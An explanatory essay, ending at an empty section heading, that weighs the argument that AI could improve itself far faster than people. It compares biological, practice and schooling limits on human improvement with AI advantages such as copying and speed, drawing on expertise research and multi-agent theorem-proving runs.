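# Limits on self-improvement in humans and AI systems, and the prospect of rapid competence across many fields

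## What does the argument claim?

Self-improvement is a lasting change that a person or system makes to itself, or to its successor, that raises its ability. People improve themselves through study and practice, but slowly. A brain changes at a biological pace, a working life lasts a few decades, and every child has to learn to read and count, whatever its parents knew. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that an artificial intelligence (AI) could escape these limits, improve much faster than any person, and perhaps become highly competent in many fields within a short time.

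Self-improvement is recursive when the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate. People most often associate an intelligence explosion with superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded that preliminary evidence suggests handing AI research and development over to AI systems could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

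### Where the argument came from

Parts of the argument are older than the source usually cited for it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces a forerunner to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann supposed that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while each machine above it can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. The version that became standard came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking.

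Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected machines to design all the later ones. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first before 2000.

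The deduction is tidy, and much of its force comes from the definition. Good starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so the argument assumes competence in many fields and doesn't have to explain it. The passage also doesn't specify how large each improvement must be. Each machine could design a better one by a smaller and smaller margin, which would fit the reasoning without leading to an explosion.

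Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noted that many people had since questioned what Good called "unquestionable", and set out a version of the argument based on a contrast with humans. People invented agriculture, science and computers, and the benefits have compounded ever since, but people have never been able to use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be much steeper. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, credited Good as perhaps the first to state the essentials of the scenario, and listed the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it much clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

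### The four premises

Drawn out of these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human self-improvement is slow because of limits that come from biology and circumstance.
2. AI systems need not have those limits.
3. Without them, improvement can be fast and can feed on itself.
4. The gains reach many fields at once.

The conclusion is that AI systems could become highly competent across many fields in a short time. The premises about AI mostly concern what is possible, so someone can accept all four of the argument's premises and still have no estimate of how likely this is or how many months or decades it would take.

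Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016; published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017) distinguishes how much more capable than humans AI could become from how easily, in time and resources, it could get there. The four premises concern how easily AI could improve and leave open how far. Improvement could be quick and still stop a little above the best human performance, if the best humans are already close to what the world allows.

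### How developers make and change an AI system

Whether the premises fit real systems depends on how people build those systems. The leading ones are large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights. *Understanding AI*, a programmer's introduction, gives the example of the Llama models, which came in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

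Training has several stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts what comes next, a program measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, a good deal of programming and some knowledge of nearly every subject people write about. The model then goes through instruction tuning, which a Belfer Center primer describes as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions.

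Models are also trained by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a math problem or a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Chan and colleagues credit this method with much of the recent progress in math and coding, where a computer can check an attempt quickly and reliably. The method matters to the argument about self-improvement because the model's own attempts supply the training material, so nobody has to write out the answers by hand. However, a large training run can take three months or more.

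Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training. The finished model is in effect a file that its owner can copy exactly, and a company with enough computers can run a huge number of copies at once, each on a different job. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's present computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

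A running copy of an AI model does not grow more skilled with experience the way a new employee does. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI* that current systems can use only what was in their training data and what someone supplies with the task. Developers get around this partly with a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the model run code, keep lasting notes in files and hand parts of a job to other copies, but the model's weights do not change.

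Anyone who wants a better system can therefore train a new model from scratch, train the existing one further, or rewrite the scaffold. They can also use more computing power to run more copies of the system or let it work longer on each problem.

### Who improves what

"Self-improvement" can mean that a system changes itself, which is how most people first picture it. For example, an agent might rewrite its own scaffold to add a tool, or set up further training of its own weights. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the AI in such cases as taking its own files as input and improving them. A change to the scaffold can take effect at once, but it leaves the underlying model's skills unchanged.

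Most current discussion of an intelligence explosion is about AI systems that help build their successors. One AI helps build a second, the second helps build a third, and each is better at the work than the one before. No system in the chain has to alter itself. This version is by far the closest to current practice. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the next generation of models, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

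How fast such a chain could move depends on which part of the technology the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software from loops in chip technology and chip production. Chan and colleagues explain that developers can use better software in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

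For most of the history of AI, engineers have improved systems that contributed little or nothing to the process. This is ordinary development rather than self-improvement, although a chart of rising test scores looks the same in either case.

In practice, these cases have no sharp boundaries, and writers define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Ord applies the term to any degree of AI involvement, even when humans still do almost all of the work. AISI gives a narrower usage, in which it means full automation with no need for human intervention. Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun while agreeing on every fact about what happens inside the companies.

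### How the premises come apart

Even if people do improve slowly for the reasons given, AI systems might run into the same obstacle, because part of what holds people back is the subject matter rather than the brain. Sotala draws on research into expertise. Weather forecasters become skilled because they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and in fields like theirs experienced practitioners may do little better than novices. An AI analyst could read a thousand times as much as a human one and still get too little feedback.

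The evidence for the first premise comes from biology and the psychology of learning. The second premise is more a matter of engineering, and some of it is easy to check. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. However, deployed models mostly do not keep learning, a limit people don't have. This is a fact about today's systems, so it does not refute a premise about what AI systems *need* to be like, but it matters a good deal to anyone who expects the conclusion to come true soon.

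Even if AI systems escape every human limit, their improvement might still slow to a halt. Yudkowsky describes one such case, the "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing. Millions of machines as gifted as von Neumann would then get only slightly more done than one, and a machine that could rewrite itself would gain very little by doing so.

The argument assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If the resulting increase is smaller, the gains can shrink toward zero. For example, if each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the first gain, however many generations follow.

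People may also remain the bottleneck. In their report on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, Toner and colleagues describe an "Amdahl's law" model, named after a rule in computer science about systems with several bottlenecks. AI takes over the coding and the running of experiments, but people still have to think up new research programs, and their pace limits the overall pace of research. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, and a better AI coder would not speed it up further. In their "expanding pie" model, human researchers keep finding that progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. In both models, the third premise fails partway through, because even a tenfold speed-up does not by itself produce the next one.

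Testing that premise requires measuring how much AI speeds up research and whether each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A doubling is consistent with either the early part of an explosion or a one-off gain.

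Toner and colleagues think such data may not settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away cases that don't fit its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could blame a limit on general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that somebody would soon fix.

AI self-improvement could also compound while staying narrow. To build better AI, a system has to be good at tasks such as writing code, running experiments and finding new algorithms. The workshop participants disagreed about whether it would then also be good at biomedicine, manufacturing or running a company. Some thought it obviously would. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data-gathering. If so, AI companies might automate their own research well before much changed elsewhere. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect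 of an intelligence explosion very seriously, acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or cyber operations long before it is superhuman in general.

AI systems can also become competent across many fields without an intelligence explosion. Pretraining on text about a vast range of subjects gives a model some ability in nearly every field before any self-improvement loop begins, and developers can then train it further in whichever fields they choose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every domain the institute tested. This is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at many things at once, but rather weak evidence that growing skill in AI research is causing the gains in other fields. Experiments on transfer, which measure how much training in one skill improves another, would test this more directly. So would measuring whether AI systems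 come to need less data to learn an unfamiliar task as AI research becomes more automated, which Toner and colleagues recommend.

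## What limits how far people can improve themselves?

The argument's first premise is that people improve slowly because of biology and circumstance. Physiologists, psychologists and economists have been measuring different limits on improvement for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Some of these limits, such as those set by the physics of nerve cells, are much firmer than others, such as the cost of going to school.

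### The brain's physical limits

The obvious way to make a brain more powerful is to make it bigger. Anthropologists have speculated that the birth canal of an upright-walking animal limits the size of a baby's head. Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) describes several obstacles that would remain even if evolution solved that one.

The brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, spends 80 percent of its energy on communication. Communication gets harder as a brain grows because cells sit farther apart and signals must travel along longer axons, the fibers that carry pulses from one neuron to the next. Thicker axons carry pulses faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40 percent. Wiring also takes up a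 larger share of a bigger brain, leaving a smaller share for the parts of cells that compute.

Primates partly avoid this because most of their neurons are barely larger in species with bigger brains, so they stay tightly packed. Humans fit roughly 100 billion neurons into a 1.4-kilogram brain. A rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms if it followed the usual rodent pattern.

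Noise limits how much further neurons can shrink. A neuron produces pulses by opening ion channels, which are protein valves in its membrane, and heat can open a single channel at random. A wide axon has enough channels for the errors to average out. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometers across, where one accidental opening can set off a pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

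Laughlin doubts that these constraints impose a hard ceiling and expects diminishing returns instead. They are also limits on brains made of neurons, which evolution has to modify piece by piece because it can't start over. Sotala points out that such constraints don't determine how useful further intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at just the level human biology can reach.

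For a person who wants to improve, however, the physical limits are effectively absolute. Nobody can decide to grow another billion neurons, but a person can still learn.

### How much a mind can hold at once

Learning and reasoning both depend on working memory, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them. The psychologist Gary Klein found that when experts mentally simulate how a situation unfolds, they usually include only about three causal factors and six steps. Sotala, who draws on this work, notes that Klein suspected limited working memory was the reason.

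Klein describes a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the switch from socialism to a market economy. The professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and did fairly well. The professor expected unemployment to rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent, but it rose more slowly because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. Less sophisticated experts named only two factors, ran no simulation and mostly relied on ideology. Three well-chosen factors can therefore produce a fairly good forecast, although a fourth, the government's caution, would have improved this one.

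People get around the limit by practicing parts of a task until they no longer have to think about them. Children who already play one instrument learn a second one faster, perhaps partly because reading music has become automatic and leaves their attention free for the new instrument. In a classic experiment described in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), more than 200 hours of practice increased the length of the random digit strings a college student could memorize from a typical 7 digits to 79.

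### What practice can do

The student's elevenfold gain may overstate how much people can improve at other tasks, because memorizing digits is unusually easy to improve at. The student knew exactly what counted as success and found out at once whether each attempt was right. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, agreed in 2009 that reliable intuition requires both repeated practice with quick feedback, which weather forecasters get, and stable links between what people can observe and what happens next. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions fairly well, but long-range political forecasting does not. The experts whom Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

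A field can also become easier to learn. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to decide what to look at. No individual forecaster could have made that change by practicing harder.

Even in fields where conditions favor improvement, practice explains less about who excels than many people believe. The popular "10,000 hours" figure comes from a 1993 study by K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues, in which the most accomplished young musicians reported having practiced alone for about that long by early adulthood. Ericsson argued that differences in performance come largely from differences in deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance.

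Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested this in 2014 by pooling 88 studies, which covered more than 11,000 people according to Macnamara et al. (2016), in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*. They measured the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation between practice and performance. After a later correction to the published figures, which Hambrick and colleagues report, the results were:

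| Field | Variance in performance explained by deliberate practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
| All fields together | 14% |

An overall share of 14 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. Practice mattered more in more predictable activities, which fits what Kahneman and Klein said about feedback. The very low figure for professions may partly reflect how hard it is to measure performance in most jobs.

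Ericsson's side disputes the numbers. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020) cites a reanalysis of only the studies that met a stricter definition of practice. In those studies, practice explained more than 50 percent of the variance after a correction for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that the definition has kept shifting, and that Ericsson at one point rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had earlier cited as evidence.

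The dispute is about why some people end up better than others, so a low figure doesn't mean that practice doesn't work. Both sides accept that expertise takes a long time to build and that training can greatly improve a person's performance. The figures also show that some people gain far more from an hour of practice than others. In one sample of chess players, the time needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours, or from about three years to about 23 at 20 hours a week.

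### Do the gains spread?

The best way to become competent in many fields would be to train an ability that helps with all of them, which is what brain-training programs are meant to do. Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related task, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer when it carries over to a loosely related one, such as from algebra to Chinese.

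Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, examined whether chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training improve skills unlike the one trained, which is called far transfer. They found that better-designed studies reported smaller benefits. They later combined 14 meta-analyses, also covering video games and exercise games, with 332 samples and 21,968 people. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report an average far-transfer effect of 0.12 standard deviations before corrections. The effect was 0.00 when they kept only studies whose control group did some other activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Near transfer, which is improvement on tasks similar to the one trained, remained after the same checks.

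They conclude that "far-transfer effects do not exist", but a large experiment published since then suggests this is too strong, at least for young children. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes in Mainz, Germany, with 572 children, either to normal lessons or to half an hour of working-memory training a day for 25 school days. Shortly after the training, the trained children were better only at working-memory tasks. A year later they were also ahead in geometry, abstract reasoning and resisting impulses, by 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years later they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

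Most earlier studies of ordinary children stopped measuring within a few months, so they could have missed gains that appear slowly. The result needs replication, since many studies conflict with it. If it holds up, it is the closest example in this literature of self-improvement that leads to further self-improvement. Berger and colleagues explain the delay with the economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman's idea that skills learned at one stage make learning at the next stage more productive. However, the children were six and seven, so the experiment isn't evidence that adults would see the same effect.

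Ordinary schooling has a much better record. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with 615,812 people and found that an additional year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points. More intelligent people tend to stay in school longer, so they used only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from this selection. One of these studies used a Norwegian reform of the 1960s that added two years of compulsory schooling in some municipalities before others, and estimated a gain of about 3.7 points per year. In the combined data, the gains appeared in every broad type of ability tested and lasted into old age.

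However, the estimates shrink as education goes on. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) summarizes them as 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an additional year of basic education, and 1.20 for an additional year of higher education. The paper questions whether even the last gain is real. Studies of higher education try to remove abler students' head start by adjusting for an early test score, but because the test is imperfect, the adjustment removes only part of it.

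Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that two years of school had a larger effect on intelligence than differences in polygenic score, a number that adds up the small effects of many gene variants. But people can't keep making these gains indefinitely. Most people in rich countries have already had the years of school that do the most good. Even at a generous 2 IQ points a year, five more years of school would add 10 points and take up an eighth of a 40-year career.

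### Starting again with each generation

Nearly all of what a person learns is lost when they die. Books and students preserve some of it, but each student starts from nothing and learns at the ordinary human pace. This learning takes longer as the total stock of knowledge grows, and that stock has grown enormously.

Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that inventors have to learn what is already known before adding to it. When there is more to learn, they can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialize more narrowly, which makes them depend on teammates for the knowledge they lack. Data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors have been older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in teams. In the working-paper version, Jones (2005) argues that the same mechanism can explain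 why doctorates have lengthened and academic collaboration has increased, and expects it to hold back long-run economic growth.

*Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this explanation. One possible objection is that new theories replace old ones, so students can skip whatever has been superseded. A reply in the post's discussion is that Newton's mechanics is still a very good approximation and physicists still have to learn it. Anyone proposing a new model also has to master the current one to show why the new one is better. Some knowledge surely becomes obsolete, but the trends Jones describes suggest that this doesn't happen fast enough to keep the burden constant.

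This limit matters more to the comparison with AI than most of the others because it gets worse as a civilization discovers more. Each generation has more to learn, so it must study longer before it can make new discoveries.

### Changing the genes

All of this leaves the brain itself unchanged. Embryo selection is the one proposal for changing it that comes with reasonably concrete numbers. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilization and implants the one whose DNA predicts the highest intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in intelligence in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014).

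They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Choosing the best of two embryos would therefore gain about 4 points, the best of ten 11.5, the best of 100 about 19 and the best of 1,000 about 24. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. These figures are maximums because they assume far better genetic prediction than was available at the time.

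Larger gains would require repeating the process. Shulman and Bostrom put the maximum at about 65 points after five generations of choosing one embryo in ten, and 130 after ten. At 25 years per generation, five generations would take 125 years and ten would take 250. They also discussed growing sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells, which could allow several generations of selection in a laboratory within a few years. Even then, the resulting child would need about two decades to grow up and get an education before helping to improve the method.

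### A person or a civilization?

Individual people improve slowly, but humanity as a whole has done much better. The brain has changed little since people invented writing, yet people can now do many things their ancestors couldn't, because they pooled what they knew, recorded it and built tools that helped them build better tools.

The philosopher Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that AI should be compared with this larger system. He builds on a 2010 essay by the software engineer Ramez Naam, who held that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of organizations of people, computers and stores of knowledge. Naam's example is the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design new processors. These processors make the computers faster, which allows better simulations and lets the computers do more of the design work. Intel is a superhuman system that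 improves its own means of improvement, but its growth didn't explode. It slowed as the company got bigger, as did Google's. Naam concluded that positive feedback loops tend to run into negative ones.

Vinding adds that progress depends on more than thinking. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power plants would produce no more electricity. People would design better machines, but by Vinding's estimate most machines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. On this view, whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the whole economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but sees a reason for doubt in recent decades, when the growth rate held steady or declined slightly even as computing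 grew exponentially.

The usual reply is that the collective still depends on human brains. In a 2012 passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon say that when a machine intelligence improves itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving." Intel's loop did not improve its engineers' intelligence. Each generation of chips gave them better tools, but their working memory stayed the same, and every new hire had to spend years learning the trade. Yudkowsky bases his contrast between human and machine improvement on the same point.

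Working in groups eases the limits on individuals without removing them. In the first year of the forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, teams beat comparably trained individuals by 0.05 to 0.10 points on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. That is a substantial gain, given that the best forecasters led the rest by only 0.12. But each team member had to read much of the same material as the others, and could share what they learned only as fast as people write and read. The narrowing of specialists that Jones describes is a sign of the same problem across a whole civilization.

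Naam and Vinding persuade me that a system can improve its own tools for decades without runaway growth. Their examples are weaker evidence about a system whose designers also improve, because they had no such system to study. But this objection works only if human thinking is the main thing slowing progress, and Vinding doubts that it is. If chips or energy are scarcer than ideas, their supply will soon limit what better designers can do.

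Comparing one person with one AI system is fair when the question is how long it takes to learn a field. When the question is whether research can speed itself up, the fair comparison is between a collective of people and a collective of AI systems, because an AI developer would run its systems in large numbers. The human collective has already sped up more than once without any change to people's brains.

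## Which of those limits do AI systems escape?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages that a digital mind could have over a human one, five from hardware and five from software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers similar ground and adds flaws in human reasoning that a digital mind might not share. Bostrom and Sotala wrote years before today's language models, and they considered any mind that runs on a computer, including an upload, which is a particular person's mind moved into software. The table compares Bostrom's list with current AI systems.

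| Bostrom's advantage | The human limit | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Demonstrated, though thinking speeds up far less than the components |
| Internal communication | Nerve signals travel at 120 meters a second or less | Demonstrated |
| Number of components | A brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons | Demonstrated |
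| Storage | Working memory holds four or five items | Demonstrated, but models can lose track of long projects |
| Reliability and lifespan | Brains tire within hours and decay within decades | Demonstrated |
| Editing | Experiments on living brains are difficult | Easy for code, hard for weights |
| Copying | Each new person starts out knowing nothing | Demonstrated |
| Shared goals | Members of a group have their own interests | Partial |
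| Shared memory | Passing on a skill takes long training | Partial |
| New mental modules | Brains have special machinery for vision but not for engineering | Hypothetical |

### Size and speed

Skull size and the energy available from food limit a brain, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Its owner can keep adding machines as long as there is enough money, electricity and chips. Transistors are also more reliable than neurons, so a digital brain could do without some of the duplication that real brains need to cope with noise.

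A processor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron at its peak. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once, but Bostrom estimates that it can't get through much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second. This is a serious handicap on problems where each step depends on the one before.

A language model with 70 billion weights may use all of them to produce a single token, and it has to finish that token before starting the next. An AI system therefore doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person.

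Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considered a more modest case, in which human-level software runs 1,000 times faster than a person. It could read a book in one second, take a college course in 10 minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall expected chip improvements alone to produce this speedup within ten years of the first human-level AI. Sotala calculates that even a 10 percent speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month every year.

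More speed can't replace every kind of ability. Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, also separates faster thought from deeper thought. Loosemore considers faster thought the safer prediction because engineers have long been speeding up hardware, while deeper thought may face limits that nobody yet understands.

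### The cost of the thousandth copy

A person needs two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the work. Sotala cites a 2010 estimate that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, excluding university. The thousandth expert takes as long and costs as much to raise as the first, so a thousand experts cost at least $216 million.

A large AI model takes three months or more to train. Suppose training costs $1 billion. The first copy is then thousands of times more expensive than a human expert. Each later copy costs only the hardware that runs it, and is ready as soon as its file is copied and loaded onto a free machine. Training costs $1 million per copy when spread over a thousand copies, and $1,000 when spread over a million. It drops below the cost of raising a child at roughly 4,000 to 4,600 copies. If training cost ten times as much,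 reaching that point would take ten times as many copies, which is still far fewer than the millions that Chan and colleagues think one company could run.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 copies of a model from the AI company Anthropic worked together on one mathematical proof. They wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 1.7 million tokens per copy per day. English text has roughly three words for every four tokens, so each copy wrote the equivalent of about 1.25 million words a day.

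A copy wrote more than 600 times as much in a day as an author who writes 2,000 words, but that comparison overstates its advantage. The team used about a thousand tokens for each line of the finished proof, so most of its output must have been reasoning, messages and failed attempts. It is fairer to compare a copy with a person thinking aloud. Someone who talked for eight hours without a break at 150 words a minute would say 72,000 words. The copy wrote about 17 times as many, although its components are ten million times faster than the brain's.

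Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million tokens of output, so one copy's day of writing costs about $67. Reading costs another $8 per million tokens, and an agent may reread the same material many times. Customers can pay double for a mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster.

The number of copies depends mainly on hardware. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, expects owners to keep making copies until the last one earns only enough to cover its running costs. Loosemore warned that if the first human-level system needed a world-class supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of such machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. Language models have turned out to be easier to run in large numbers, because training one takes far more computing than running a copy.

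### Skills, memory and aging

Each copy of a model starts with everything the model learned in training. If a model has learned to write computer-checkable proofs, a million copies can write them at once without separate training. This is probably the largest difference between AI systems and people, since most of the human cost in the previous calculation comes from teaching the same things to one person after another.

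Bostrom imagined a stronger version, in which a billion copies of a program could periodically synchronize their databases, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Current systems do this only crudely. A running copy's weights stay fixed, so other copies can benefit from its discoveries only by reading what it wrote down, as people do, though they read much faster.

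Sotala also suggested that digital minds could trade skills as self-contained modules. This depends on skills being separable, and Bostrom adds that direct transfer would require minds to store their knowledge in a common format. Language models that different companies have trained separately don't share a format, so nobody can copy the knowledge of French from one model into another.

A model's weights don't age, and a copy doesn't get bored. Sotala describes how an upload might deal with fatigue by saving a copy while it is rested, deleting the tired one, and starting again from the saved version. Language models already work somewhat like this, since each new session begins from the same weights. Something like fatigue can still build up within a long job. Anthropic's mathematical agents lost track of their projects, and the company credits better record-keeping with reducing "memory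 degradation".

AI systems also don't fully escape the need to start again with each generation. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, the model has to learn to read, as a child does. But training takes months, and one training run serves every copy, so the growing burden of knowledge that slows human researchers falls on the training run instead of on each worker.

### What teams of copies have achieved

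A single copy works on one thing at a time. Anthropic's engineers run several in parallel so that they can divide a large project and specialize. How much this helps depends on how much of the work can proceed side by side. Sotala gives the formula behind Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95 percent of the work can be divided, a thousand copies finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies only 20 times as fast. But Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterargument that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the divisible share tends to be larger.

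Mathematics has provided the most impressive examples. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that human authors skip. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem over several years.

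In August 2026, dozens of copies of an internal Anthropic model finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic reported the following month. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents repeatedly finished steps faster than they had forecast. One took two hours and sixteen minutes on a step that another had expected to take weeks.

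Earlier attempts with the same kind of agents had failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from the Columbia University group that built the platform for the successful run, attributes those failures to agents losing track of which results depended on which and duplicating one another's work. The platform keeps a shared map of every statement still to prove, and each agent can look up what is ready to work on.

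The experiment with 1,000 copies repeated the proof without that platform. Martin and colleagues appointed one agent as leader and 999 as helpers, and gave them a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. The agents needed 28.7 hours. At the same rate, a single copy would have needed more than three years to write as many tokens. But the researchers gave the agents a head start by supplying a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run.

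The larger team finished about nine times faster. It used a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, although it was probably at least ten times as big. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different models and tools, but it suggests that the extra copies added much less than their number would imply. Martin and colleagues also found that more than half of their earlier runs with 100 agents on one computer ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

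Both runs started from a proof that people had already found. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing new about mathematics from the Fermat result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do. Large teams of agents have also found new mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI proved in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians consider among the most important in their field.

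Proofs suit this way of working unusually well because a big theorem splits into thousands of small ones, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. A careless agent can therefore waste time, but it can't add a faulty proof to the result.

### Where copies get in each other's way

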